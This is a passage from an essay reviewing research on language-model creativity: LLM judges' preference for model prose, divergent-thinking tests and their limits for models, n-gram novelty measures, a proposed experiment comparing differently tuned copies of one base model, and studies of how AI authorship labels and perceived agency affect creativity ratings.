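People found the two groups about equally creative. Llama gave every story by a model a perfect 5, so its scores can't be used to tell the best of them from the worst. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but Llama hadn't written any of the stories, so it looks more like a general preference for models' prose.

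Llama's marks for the human stories varied more. Kendall's rank correlation between its marks and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People gave high marks for creativity to stories they also found novel, surprising and valuable, while Llama's marks for creativity correlated mostly with elaboration, the amount of detail in a story.

The agreement on creativity is better than it looks, because each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlate at 0.2, the averages would be so noisy that even a perfect judge would score only about 0.4 on this scale. Llama's 0.23 for creativity is more than half of that, but its 0.01 for surprise is still close to zero. Translation may also have blurred the differences between stories. Models produced all the Italian versions, and many of the raters probably read those, since over 90% were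 native Italian speakers.

These results cast doubt on some of the evidence about post-training. Shypula and colleagues used a language model to score stories. So did Karouzos and colleagues, whose judge chose the final models' stories more than 97% of the time. A judge that favors polished, detailed prose would produce the same result whether or not the stories were more creative. But Tutone and colleagues didn't test stories by base models, so they haven't shown that those verdicts were wrong. The results for effective semantic diversity in programs aren't affected, because they didn't rely on a judge.

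### Creativity tests made for people

Well-known tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, include the alternate-uses task and the Torrance tests. In the alternate-uses task, people list uses for a common object. For a brick, building a house is an ordinary answer, and holding down paper is a more creative one. The Torrance tests include tasks such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event and completing an unfinished drawing. Raters score the answers to both tests.

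The divergent-association task (DAT) needs no raters. People name ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and software compares the words' embeddings. If $v_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and there are $N$ valid words, the score is

$$100\left(1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j)\right)$$

The cosine is near 1 for words with similar meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones, so a list with an average cosine of 0.2 scores 80. Doshi and Hauser gave their writers this test, and Schapiro and colleagues used it to choose how strongly to alter their models' weights.

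Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the DAT to 35 models, 700 times each. Larger models scored higher, but each increase in size helped less. The comparison group of 26,585 people averaged 80.86. In an earlier study, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, GPT-4 scored above the human average.

Models also do well on the other tests. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) report in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* that models beat the average person in most comparisons of divergent thinking, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. The best people have usually done at least as well as the models. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found that leading models matched the average person on a word-association test but scored below the top performers. In *Time-on-task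 and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, models scored higher on average on the alternate-uses task, but the best answers from people given better instructions and more time were about as good as the models' best.

None of this shows that the models are creative, because a test can be valid for people and not for models. Someone who can multiply six-digit numbers in their head is probably good at mathematics, but a pocket calculator isn't. The DAT is useful for people because those who do well on it also tend to do well on other creative tasks. Researchers still have to establish that relationship for models. Zhuo and colleagues did find the same diminishing returns when models wrote film summaries, but they scored the summaries by the distance between words too, so this was partly the same test.

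Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) give a stronger reason for doubt in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*. No family of models, at any temperature, scored higher on the DAT than lists of nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a dictionary database. Most families scored higher when the prompt asked them to maximise their DAT score, so they seem to have learned how the test works. Huang and colleagues raise a related worry that the classic tests, which are older than the models, may be in their training data along with good answers.

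A high score also doesn't require variety across lists. The DAT compares only the words within one list, so a model that gave the same high-scoring list every time would still score well, and the test could miss mode collapse completely. GPT-4-turbo, which scored lower than GPT-4, put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists.

Nakajima and colleagues propose adding a cue, so that a model has to name ten words that differ from each other but are all associated with, for example, "unity". Random words now fail because they are unrelated to the cue. Smaller model families often did best, while the more advanced ones chose more fitting but less novel words. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that training and alignment cause this shift. The families also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment.

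Even a perfect test of divergent thinking would measure only part of creativity. As *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) points out, people also have to select and refine their ideas. Preference tuning may well make a model better at selecting ideas while reducing its divergent thinking, and these tests would detect only the reduction.

### Searching the training data for novelty

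Another approach is to look for a text's phrases in a large collection of existing text. Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the Creativity Index, in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), the study Padmakumar and colleagues cited as evidence that RLHF makes text less original. For each length $L$, software calculates $U_L$, the share of a text's words that aren't part of any sequence of $L$ or more words found in the collection. The index adds up these shares. Tutone and colleagues used lengths from 5 to 12:

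$$\text{Creativity Index} = \sum_{L=5}^{12} U_L$$

Suppose a poem has 20 words, the first eight appear together on some web page, and no other sequence of five or more words appears anywhere. For lengths 5 to 8, 12 of the 20 words are unmatched, so the unmatched share is 0.6 at each length. For lengths 9 to 12, every word is unmatched, so the share is 1. The eight shares add up to an index of 6.4 out of a possible 8.

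A published poem would score zero because its whole text is already on the web, so Lu and colleagues remove documents that copy or quote a human text before scoring it.

In Tutone and colleagues' experiment, the index correlated only 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. Noisy ratings can't explain this, since a perfect measure would have reached about 0.6 on the same assumption as before. The index seems better suited to detecting copying, since a low score is good evidence that a text isn't new.

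Most developers don't publish their training data, so Tutone and colleagues instead searched RedPajama, a public collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens. With an open model like OLMo 3, researchers can search the text the model learned from. This helps them judge whether an idea is new to the model, the question Boden's definition raises, but only partly settles it. An exact search would find Shakespeare's line about sleep but might miss the same comparison in other words.

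Researchers can also use open data to learn why a model gives an answer that looks creative. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tested three models at different points in their training by showing them ten words and asking for the three that differed most. All three models concentrated their probability on words that were likely to occur together in the training text, so familiarity influenced their answers even though the task was meant to reward difference.

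### One base model, trained four ways

Since the automatic instruments are so weak, a decisive study needs human judges. It also needs to separate the kinds of training that people call alignment. Researchers could start with one open base model and train four copies of it with the same algorithm, the same penalty for drifting and the same number of paired answers:

- The safety version learns to prefer safe answers to dangerous requests, and sees no creative writing.
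- The instruction version learns to prefer answers that do what the prompt asks, whether or not they are well written.
- The crowd version learns from ordinary readers' choices between pairs of poems.
- The expert version learns from poets' and editors' choices between the same pairs.

The crowd and expert versions would differ only in whose choices they learned from. Researchers could train a fifth copy on the same pairs, with a coin toss deciding which poem counts as better. This would test GX-Chen and colleagues' argument by showing how much narrowing happens when the choices don't reflect anyone's taste. They should also repeat each kind of training several times, because different runs can converge on different answers.

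Each version, including the untouched base model, then writes poems on topics that weren't in the training pairs. Using the same prompt for every version would favour whichever one it happened to suit, since a base model may need a few example poems before it writes one at all, while a tuned model may perform best with verbalized sampling. To match the elicitation effort, researchers could try the same 20 prompts and three temperatures on every version, using practice topics, and keep the combination that works best for each.

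Researchers would also vary the number of poems that selectors choose from, using 1, 10 and 100. Selectors who don't know which version of the model wrote each poem would choose the most original one they considered worth publishing. Broken outputs should count towards the number, because a user would have to read or discard them too. When there is only one poem, researchers should report the results both with failures counted as losses and with failures replaced.

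Other experts, who had no part in the training or selection, would then see two poems on the same topic, one from the base model and one from a tuned version. As in West and Potts's contest, some experts would choose the more original poem and others the better one. A panel of ordinary readers would also choose the better poem, because the crowd version may have improved in ways that experts don't care about. All the judges should know that a language model wrote every poem. Otherwise, they might guess that a person wrote the rougher poem and favor it for that reason.

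Finally, researchers should search the training data for the winning poems. A base model can reproduce an obscure Victorian poem, and a judge who had never read it might find it very original.

### How many judgments the study needs

If the two models are equally good, each should win about half of the comparisons. Suppose experts actually prefer one of them 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of judgments must be at least

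$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}\right)^2}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 194$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a preference of 55% would take about 783 judgments, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

An even split among 194 judgments would also be informative. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so the true preference would probably be between 43% and 57%, which would rule out a preference of 60%. An even split in a much smaller study would show very little.

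The judgments have to be independent. If 194 experts compared the same two poems, the result would apply only to those two poems, so each comparison needs a new pair. Judgments by the same expert also tend to be alike. If each expert judged ten pairs and those judgments had a correlation of 0.1, researchers would need 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 369 instead of 194. West and Potts collected 240 comparisons for originality, but they used only five poems per model on each topic.

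The selectors would have more to read than the judges. They would choose 194 poems from each of five models (the base model and the four main versions), picking each poem from a batch of 100. That means reading 97,000 poems, which would take about 540 hours at 20 seconds each. This is a lot of work for one laboratory but very little compared with the human feedback that Meta collected for Llama 2. Using four-line poems keeps the reading time down, though the result might not hold for novels.

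### What each position predicts

The table lists four positions on what happened to a tuned version. "Ahead" means experts choose its poems as more original at least 60% of the time.

| Position | One usable poem, plain request | Best of 100, best prompt | Which poems readers value more | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability lost | Base probably ahead | Base ahead | No prediction | The tuned version draws level at the best of 100 |
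| Default changed | Base ahead | Level | No prediction | The base stays ahead at the best of 100, or was never ahead |
| Value shifted | Base ahead | Base ahead or level | The tuned version's | Neither experts nor ordinary readers value the tuned version's poems more |
| No real loss | Level, or tuned version ahead | Level, or tuned version ahead | No prediction | The base is ahead in either condition |

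"Value shifted" could be true together with either "ability lost" or "default changed".

The number of poems sampled from each model matters because the gap between the models can grow with it, as pass@k results show for mathematics. If single poems from the base and tuned models were equally good on average, but the base model's best of 100 was better, tuning would have preserved average quality but lost the rare best poems. That would be evidence against the claim of "no real loss", even though most users would never notice.

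If the base model's best output out of 100 beat the tuned model's, that would show that the tuned model hadn't caught up given the same effort, but it wouldn't prove that the tuned model had lost the ability. Researchers could then vary the prompts and the number of samples separately to find out which had failed to help.

Comparing the tuned versions would show why any of them fell behind. If only the crowd version did, the cause would be ordinary readers' taste, and developers could try asking different readers. If the expert and coin-toss versions fell behind by the same amount, taste would be an unlikely cause and the algorithm a more likely one. If the safety version fell behind, that would be the best evidence yet for an alignment tax on creativity in the strict sense.

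The experiment would test the four positions directly against each other, but its result would apply only to one base model, one algorithm and one kind of poem. Several laboratories would have to repeat the experiment with larger models before anyone could say what alignment does in general.

### The same work under different labels

Even a perfect version of this study wouldn't settle whether any of the models is creative, because people who accept the agency condition don't think the poems are enough to show that. Some experiments address this question more directly by changing what people believe about who or what made a work while keeping the work the same.

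Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Most of the experiments used poems or prose by ChatGPT. Telling readers that an AI had been involved lowered their evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. Readers also rated prizewinning stories by human writers lower when told that an AI had been involved.

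The effect on creativity ratings was less consistent. The paper's *Online Appendix* reports that readers in the first experiment rated poems as less creative when they believed ChatGPT, rather than "a poet", had written them. In the second experiment, where the alternative was "a participant in a prior study", the difference in creativity ratings wasn't significant. Respect for poets may therefore explain part of the first result.

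*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labeling a story as human or AI had no reliable effect on ratings of its creativity or originality when 254 people each read one of two stories by Claude. Average evaluations were about 4% lower with the AI label (4.52 out of 7, versus 4.72 with the human label), but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size, so its result doesn't contradict the larger study. The labels did have a huge effect on estimates of writing time. People guessed that the story took about 148 minutes to write with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label.

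For Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, judges chose between passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 styles, and GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. The table shows how often 556 people and 13 AI models chose GPT-4's passage as the better match for the style:

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
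| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Labels swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The labels shifted people's judgments by 13.7 percentage points and AI judges' by 34.3, which is another reason to keep AI judges out of the proposed study. The judges were asked about style, so the result isn't directly about creativity.

Studies of pictures have found similar effects. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, people rated images lower when they were labelled as AI-made, especially on how expensive and skilful they looked. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025) combined 26 studies of judgments related to knowledge and meaning and found a moderate bias that varied with people's age and the style of the art. In one experiment described in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023), only people who already believed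 that creativity is uniquely human showed the bias.

These results could mean that the maker is part of what people mean by "creative", so learning that an AI wrote a poem gives them a reason to withdraw the word. Or the label may distort their judgment of the poem, just as a high price may make people enjoy a wine more without being part of what "delicious" means. A label also changes several beliefs at once, including how much effort people think the work took, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of beliefs about agency.

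### Agency and creativity in Moruzzi's survey

Caterina Moruzzi tried to vary agency directly in *Perceptions of Creativity in Artistic and Scientific Processes* (2022), a survey that Pearson and colleagues cite. In July 2021, 161 people responded, mostly academics and students. The survey used two short texts, one about painting a picture and the other about discovering a vaccine. The maker was a person, an AI or a team. In some versions of the painting text, the maker chose the colours, looked at the canvas and decided when to stop. In others, the maker picked colours at random and suddenly lifted the brushes.

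On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated the AI 0.88 points less creative than a person for the painting and 1.00 point less for the vaccine. *Creative Agents* (Moruzzi, 2023) reports that the more agency people attributed to a maker, the more creative they considered the process. *The (Artificial) Physicality of Creativity* (Moruzzi, 2022) found no significant difference between an AI with a robot body and one that was software only.

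The link between agency and creativity fits the agency condition, but the texts make it hard to interpret. A painter who picks colours at random lacks judgment as well as agency, and people may have objected to the lack of judgment. Teams of two people scored 0.68 points lower than one person across the two texts, although two people presumably have no less agency than one. Some respondents said they couldn't judge creativity without seeing the painting, which suggests the product mattered to them too. Moruzzi notes that opinions may have changed, because the survey took place before generative AI became popular.

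A better survey could show people the same picture and tell them that it came from a deliberate painter, from spilled paint, or from a system that reliably produces good and varied pictures but has no intentions. If people called the system creative but not the spill, they would be using the word much as Langland-Hassan and Pearson and colleagues do. If they called neither creative, this would support Paul and Stokes's claims about ordinary language. The survey should also measure whether people think the system has intentions, since some might call it creative only because they assume it does.

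Such a survey would be relevant to the agency condition because Paul and Stokes defend it partly by appealing to how people talk, and Pearson and colleagues think a theory of creativity should broadly fit current usage. But usage can't settle the matter by itself. English speakers used to call whales fish, and a survey at the time would have recorded this accurately without showing that whales were fish. Biologists could settle that question by examining whales, but philosophers may already agree on everything an experiment could show about a model and still disagree about whether to call it creative.
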